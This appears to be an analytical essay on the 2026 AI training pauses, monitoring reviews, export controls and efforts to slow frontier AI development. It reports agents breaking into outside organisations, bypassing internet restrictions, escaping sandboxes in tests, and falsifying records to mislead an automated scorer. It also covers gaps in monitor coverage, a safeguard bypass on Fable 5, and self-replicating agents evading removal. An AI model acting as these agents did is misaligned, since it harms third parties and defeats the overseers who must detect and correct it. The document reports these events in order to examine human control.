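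OpenAI said that the pause had not halted all research, and that projects could resume one at a time as they met the new security requirements, starting with safety projects. The largest planned reinforcement learning run had to wait longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted it on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments.

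Meanwhile, on 7 August, OpenAI had said that its next flagship model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused parts of Astra's development, although the model had played no part in the break-in. It told the White House voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did have this ability and that its safeguards were good enough for a release that month. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first, then widen access for defensive work.

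OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but did not give a figure. Monitoring is a continuing expense. It takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the monitored models, so OpenAI spends about $20 on monitoring for every $100 it spends running these agents. A rival with the same budget and no monitoring could run a fifth more agents. That is a real disadvantage, but a company with a good product can probably bear it.

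### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an agent in a training run got limited internet access that OpenAI had meant to block. It questioned a public chatbot while looking for the answer to its task. This time a monitor detected the behaviour, and a person acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI abandoned training of that model altogether, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

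OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, a much broader pause than the one in the summer. It announced this on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the pause alongside that disclosure, while OpenAI's own account links it to the incident of 20 September. The company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again in future.

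OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company did not announce this until 23 October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have thought its most important training was still paused.

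OpenAI ended the pause on the basis of its own tests. It had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and they succeeded by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws they found and said the tests had revealed no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding it from the monitors. This is a lower standard than having no route at all, and OpenAI both chose it and judged that it had met it. By November the company could halt a research model within 35 seconds of deciding to, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, though in September much of the trouble had been in making that decision.

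While training was on hold, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The news came out on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, so good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't guarantee it in the next.

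OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is probably the best evidence that the company will give something up. Customers would have paid for the model, whereas a pause in training costs money only later, if at all. The decision also suggests that researchers who object can still change the company's plans, an influence they would lose if agents took over their work. The sacrifice was limited, since Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year.

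### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 past test runs had found that Claude broke into three organisations. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared this with OpenAI's pause. Like OpenAI, Anthropic stopped only part of its training, and on 31 August it gave the length of the pause as several weeks.

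Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed. In February it had also dropped a formal pledge to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It then paused anyway, so the company didn't need a pledge to stop for a few weeks. It is harder to say whether it would stop for much longer without one.

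More details emerged in October, when Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before selling shares to the public. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, four models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A setup mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. In one case, a model gained control of another organisation's system and read somebody's personal data. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with each other, which makes these incidents milder than OpenAI's, although the sessions were long enough for somebody to have noticed.

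The same filing disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training the next model, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The two announcements may concern the same model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would make it the only pause in this section taken purely as a precaution.

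UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that this delay was from November to January and that Anthropic would extend it if it was still unhappy with its safeguards by then. Staff had used the time to fix more than 18,000 flaws in the company's internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently suspended public releases of new ones. Postponing internal use is the more unusual step, because a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

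Anthropic warned investors in a filing that pauses could reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The warning does not seem to have worried investors much, since Anthropic raised $81 billion three weeks later in the largest share offering on record. The shares had fallen below their offer price by the end of November, though not necessarily because of concern about pauses.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

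The companies made all the judgements about when it was safe to resume. Outsiders examined parts of OpenAI's systems twice, and each time the terms limited what they could establish.

Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the break-in. They accepted no payment and read more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they could say whether it had removed anything important. Their work confirms what the agents did during the main week of the attack, but doesn't cover the warning signs in training, OpenAI's own investigation or the repairs. Wijk and his colleagues also found that at least 20 percent of the agents in their data showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own activity, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications. The agents were trying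 to mislead the automatic scorer rather than people, but future investigators who rely on such records could be misled too.

The other review tested OpenAI's monitoring more generally. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, and published a summary on 22 October. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75 to 94 percent of the activity of OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring. The remaining 6 to 25 percent would have gone unwatched however good the monitors were.

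OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the review, which assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. The company has since said it patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the two groups agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and this time the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had cut.

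METR wants independent investigators to examine the causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. They would check whether particular training runs had rewarded the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, so an investigation during a pause of that length would probably finish after training had resumed.

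### Whether people stayed in control

On a favourable reading of these events, people noticed a problem, stopped the work, made repairs and resumed when they chose to. A good deal of evidence supports this reading. Both companies interrupted work they considered important, even though they compete closely. There is no report of an agent that kept running after staff had stopped it. OpenAI also improved with practice. It took nine days to recognise its part in the break-in, but it caught the September incident the same day and then stopped far more of its work.

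The pauses can also be read less favourably, because the companies were slow to notice the problem. OpenAI overlooked its first warnings for eight weeks, and Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. After reviewing its agents' past activity, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised behaviour. Google did not disclose until September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal had asked about it. The pauses were also short, and each company decided for itself what would count as safe.

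The complaint about the pause's length seems to me the weakest, or at least it depends on the others. If OpenAI really closed the important gaps in 11 days, it had little reason to wait for 30, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it did. The late detection is more serious, because people can only stop what they know about. In July the damage was limited, partly because the agents were after something of little value and Hugging Face caught them. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Nobody can know whether it will be the last, but agents that were better at hiding could certainly have gone unnoticed for longer.

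There is strong evidence that developers can stop their agents, and fairly good evidence that they will do so for a few weeks. The events of 2026 did not test whether they would stop for a year, or while a rival was about to overtake them. The companies were bad at noticing trouble without help in the summer and somewhat better in the autumn.

### Stopping agents and steering the technology

Each pause aimed to make further training safe, not to change the course of the technology. Regaining control of a company's agents does not in itself change that course. The pauses delayed some models by weeks and changed their form somewhat by adding monitors and restrictions. They did not change whether companies would build more capable agents, or for whose benefit.

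Other developers didn't wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month that OpenAI stopped its training for the second time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, a few hours after Amodei published his essay of 30 November, OpenAI said that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is much the same competitive pressure as in the argument for lost control. It evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent OpenAI's two short pauses, which totaled about 25 days, or 7 percent of a year, but it would grow with every month that a company waited alone.

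One of Anthropic's measures is meant to slow progress itself. The company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, so that each improvement doesn't immediately contribute to the next. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

Suppose a new generation of models takes 200 days to build, or 100 days if research speeds up. The wait could lengthen these build times by at most the following amounts.

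| Wait | Generation of 200 days | Generation of 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7% | 14% |
| 60 days | 30% | 60% |
| 90 days | 45% | 90% |

The true effect would be smaller, because staff and older models keep working during the wait. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. Offsetting that would require doubling the time between generations, and a 14-day wait adds far less. One advantage of the rule is that it slows development more as generations get shorter, without anybody having to change it. But it would slow the technology as a whole only if Anthropic's rivals also waited.

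Amodei doesn't think that companies could go much further. In the essay announcing the delay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He seems to mean that whoever stopped would lose to somebody who didn't, not that stopping is physically impossible, since his own company had just put off its next training run. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By the same reasoning, its competitors would probably carry on unless they had reached that conclusion too.

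## Government power over chips, electricity and model releases

A government can stop a developer that wants to continue, and it can hold the developer's rivals to the same rule. In June 2026 the United States stopped one developer within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and by the end of the evening both models had stopped working for all users.

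Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to selected organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified flaws in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor. It later gave the exploit task to eight other models, and all of them completed it, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that the Commerce Department has no power over.

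### Who lost access, and why the order ended

Reports disagree about who lost access. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* describes the suspension for foreign nationals that the order required. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, Anthropic said it was switching the models off for all customers. It later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and it failed at 9:59 pm Eastern time, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

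| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

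The controls lasted 18 days. S&P Global (2026) describes the reversal as partial, perhaps because Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Anthropic received notice that the controls on both models were lifted.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its compute. Anthropic says the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the government probably gained more from the promises than from the filter.

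### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter, a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm knows of no earlier case in which officials used these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or purpose.

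Anthropic also probably was not exporting anything. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model stays on the provider's computers. Commerce had concluded in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department had none.

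Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. With effort, engineers can also work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner as an export. An American customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

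The order's weak legal basis made no difference in June, because Anthropic obeyed before arguing against it. The company had reasons to avoid a long fight, since it had filed for a stock market listing on 1 June and was already suing the Pentagon, which had moved to label it a supply-chain risk after contract talks failed. A legally doubtful order can therefore work for a few weeks against a company that needs the government's goodwill, but over several years a court would probably have to decide whether it was lawful.

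Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that such letters don't need approval from other departments. The department can therefore issue them quickly, but it can also withdraw a product worldwide on its own without publishing a rule, as several members of Congress complained. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

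Unlike most rules about releases, the order affected Anthropic's internal research as well as its sales. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models for two weeks.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the broad release of its next model without a government order. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, would start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It added that this shouldn't become the normal procedure, an objection Fortune (2026) also reported. Quartz (2026) says that the administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

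An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. When a congressman asked Kessler whether he could compel a developer to take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as an instruction. The government therefore influenced the timing of two leading products within a month, but it did not interrupt the training of either company's next model.

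### Why AI has physical points of control

Training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build. A few allied governments can therefore withhold the chips, much as exporters withheld equipment for enriching uranium.

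The chips also need electricity, and the largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A site that size is hard to hide, and it usually needs a grid connection, which a utility or regulator can refuse. Developers can avoid some of the wait for a connection by generating power from gas on site, as xAI did in Memphis, but the turbines need permits too.

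Cutting off electricity is a blunt means of control, because a utility can't tell whether the computers in a building are training a new model or serving a hospital. Electricity is more useful for deciding which data centres get built and for finding them. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both their chip imports and their power use. Comparing the two could expose undeclared chips, at least at large sites. Smaller sites would be harder to spot, because 750 chips need only about a megawatt, which many factories use.

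Controls on sales of new chips have the most effect while the stock is growing quickly. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, as in the estimate used for automated research, today's chips will make up only 30 percent of next year's stock, and a government that starts controlling sales now could still influence the other 70 percent. If growth slowed to 20 percent a year, today's chips would make up 83 percent of next year's stock, and the controls could influence only the remaining 17 percent.

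### How many chips reached China anyway

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions have not kept the chips out, though estimates of how many got through vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China by the end of 2025, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware. That could mean 1.5 million of the newer chips if all the power goes to the chips themselves.

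Criminal cases have involved far smaller quantities. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, alleging that $510 million of servers went to China. The defendants allegedly showed auditors substitute machines with the identification labels from the original servers. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. At roughly $40,000 per installed chip and eight chips per server, the two cases together involve about 13,000 chips, which is under 1 percent of the SemiAnalysis figure and about 5 percent of the lowest estimate.

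Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This shows that the controls were leaky, but not that they had no effect. Smugglers had to pay for shell companies and forged papers, and nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

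In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company based in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centres that share work count together towards the limit, and operators must keep records of who owns their customers. The rule avoids the legal question over Fable 5 because it restricts the shipment and use of chips, which are physical goods.

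The rule also covers chips already in place. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says that data centres already serving such customers on that scale have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. American officials can't easily seize chips in Malaysia, but they can refuse to let the owner buy more. That threat should work on an operator that wants next year's chips, but less well on one that is content with what it has or has found a smuggler. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that most exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

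### What a small cluster can do

A limit that makes it hard to train a model may do little to stop people running one. Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual estimate. A cluster of 750 H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would need a little over two years to train a similar model, and far longer to train one of today's best.

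Suppose the cluster runs agents instead, at only 10 percent of its top speed. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of one) needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the cluster can handle 375,000 tokens a second. If each agent processes 100 tokens a second, about 3,750 agents can work at once, day and night, which would be enough to replace the clerks at a great many wholesalers.

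Better software weakens the limit further. If training efficiency triples each year, then a year from now the same cluster could train that GPT-4 equivalent in about eight months. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same ability, and each lower limit would cover more ordinary businesses.

Open-weight models are the other weak point in government control. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trailed the best closed models by about four months. If a government permanently blocked a closed model, people could expect a comparable open one within about four months, and no provider could switch it off after its release. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports complaints that even the June suspension gave Chinese developers of open models valuable time. But the lag might grow if closed models stayed unreleased,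 because other developers couldn't distil them. Control over chips would also slow developers who were trying to catch up.

### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model for testing, and can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

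The Commission's powers rest on a published law with a right of appeal, so they come closer than the June letter to what Anthropic said it wanted. They apply only to the European market, so a developer could give up its European customers and keep training in the United States. European firms would then compete with foreign ones that still had the model. Because developers don't want to lose a market as large as Europe, the Commission can influence the form a model takes, but it has less influence over whether anyone builds it.

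### Whether agents already at work could be withdrawn

The June suspension showed that a provider can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening if the model runs on the provider's own computers. But the model was only three days old, and Anthropic's older models still worked, so customers could return to what they had used the week before. Even so, National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to search their internal tools and customer systems for anything that used the two models, because some companies might not know where they depended on them.

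A firm whose agents had run its accounts for five years might have no clerks left to take over, so it would be much worse off, especially if every comparable model were withdrawn at once. A government could still switch the agents off, but it would have to accept the damage. Withdrawing them gradually, so that firms had time to hire and train people, would do less damage.

Open-weight agents are harder to withdraw because there is no provider that a government can order to shut them off. A firm that uses them in place of its staff still has an address, a tax return and a computing bill, so inspectors could enforce a ban much as they enforce employment or safety law. Enforcement would be difficult if an agent had no owner.

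*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that works without supervision, earns enough to pay its own costs, copies itself to new computers and adapts when conditions change. An agent could keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which doesn't require a legal identity, and some providers of models and computing already accept cryptocurrency. A few experimental agents hold their own funds, but most of them make money in only one way, usually by issuing novelty cryptocurrencies.

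In April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought agents were still too unreliable on long tasks to support themselves, and that they often broke something when they modified themselves. As evidence, they cited the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index. The top score has since risen steeply. Projects in the index have an average price of about $600, which allows a rough test of whether an agent could break even.

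| Best success rate | Expected income per attempt | Computing limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $15 | $30 |
| 15.8% (July 2026) | $95 | $150 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $248 | $150, if unchanged |

On these figures an agent could now make a profit, but the test makes this look easier than it would be. The agent would have to find clients, pass the marketplace's identity checks and charge the prices humans charge while competing with other agents. It would also need a substitute for the best model, because Anthropic runs that model and could cut off access. An agent using an open-weight model about four months behind might still lose money today, though perhaps not for long.

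Qu and colleagues argue that central control would make such agents rarer but couldn't prevent them entirely. They say an agent's survival depends on whether its copies multiply faster than people remove them. Suppose there are 100 copies, growing by 10 percent a day. If the authorities remove 12 percent a day, about 13 are left after 100 days. If they remove 8 percent, there are more than 700. So the authorities don't need to catch every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones appear. The few remaining copies that earned money from odd jobs would hardly affect the course of the economy. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual purchases of computing and freezing the agents' funds. Cloud companies could do much of this monitoring if they had to know who their customers were, as the November rule requires for some.

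### Power without the will to use it

American officials had much the same legal powers all summer but used them unevenly. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic three days after a release, over a flaw that many other models shared. It was far slower to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that officials suspect of smuggling. Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that Commerce received a classified warning about the company in May, and that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to blacklist it. President Trump defended the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said that relations with China were good.

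By July, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had added nobody to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, although it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. A bigger budget would help inspectors find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't ensure that officials acted on the findings.

A scandal seems to have changed this. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for more sales to China, admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying. He had resigned by 12 November, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026), and the rule on rented chips came out within days. The scandal may only have hastened the rule, which industry had long expected. But BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and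 the National Security Council had directed and written it, which suggests that other parts of the government had lost patience with Commerce.

Governments also have reasons not to restrict agents too much. They want tax revenue and military uses, and they worry about rivals. All the American measures described here concerned hacking, spying or China's access to computing. An official who wanted to slow the replacement of workers could find the same chips and data centres, but would need a different law and a government willing to give up some of the growth it expects from agents.

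## The attempt to agree on a slower pace

A government that slowed its own AI developers would worry about developers abroad, much as each developer worries about the others. In 2026, people inside the leading companies campaigned for everybody to slow down together, as a way round this problem. Their campaign is a test of the competition step in the argument for lost control, which is the prediction that no company or state will hold back for long on its own. That prediction does not rule out their holding back jointly.

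### From a dropped pledge to an open letter

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The expectation of falling behind was apparently enough to change its policy, as with Dafoe's generals, who modernise to avoid a defeat they have only imagined. Anthropic still paused some of its training that summer, so competition seems to have made it unwilling to keep an open-ended promise but still able to stop briefly.

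In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's main condition, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), was that developers could verify that their rivals had slowed or stopped. Otherwise someone could use the slowdown to secretly get ahead.

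The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

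The letter's vagueness helped it collect signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed now, and whatever they thought the worst danger was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, complained that the letter played down the danger for the same reason. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the text. Even so, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, though the signers included many of the most senior researchers.

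The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their account carries some weight because they know this pressure at first hand. It is also convenient for them to believe, since it lets people regret the pace while they keep building AI.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In mid-September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and wrote that companies must now improve their models more slowly. By pacing he means that they take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He does not mean that they stop training. He proposed three steps:

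1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

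Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in. AI companies would need the government's help to agree on limits, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict their output. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. Current models can break into computers and deceive people, so researchers now have plenty to study. He estimates that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

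Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, replied, "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would barely affect the feedback loop in AI research.

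Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of one of its own models. In August, according to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company had phoned President Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories.

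None of the executives who endorsed the essay named a rate of progress they would accept. OpenAI made the only new promise in their replies, which was to let people watch.

In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety called on all frontier developers to set up a pacing framework among themselves at once, without waiting for Washington. An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes how one could work. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops the related work and tells the others, who stop too until somebody has found adequate precautions. The paper's versions range from a voluntary arrangement, which relies on public pressure, to a legal duty. Under any of them, a developer that paused would know that its rivals were supposed to pause too, which OpenAI did not know in September.

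By November, Amodei was proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In the same essay, he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. His position is consistent if a speed limit is much easier to agree on than a pause, but a speed limit has its own problems.

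### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the six were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign.

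Each company undertakes to do four things:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats;
- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive the reports.

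The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The text also has the companies meet to develop standards, and says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own.

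The accord sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Zuckerberg could therefore praise it without changing his mind about a slowdown. Rival companies can evidently sign a common text within weeks of a proposal, at least when the text doesn't require any of them to slow down.

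### The race as a game

A game between two players, who might be companies or states, can show why it is difficult to slow down together. Each chooses to slow or to race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| A player's payoff | If the other slows | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| From slowing | 3 | 0 |
| From racing | 4 | 1 |

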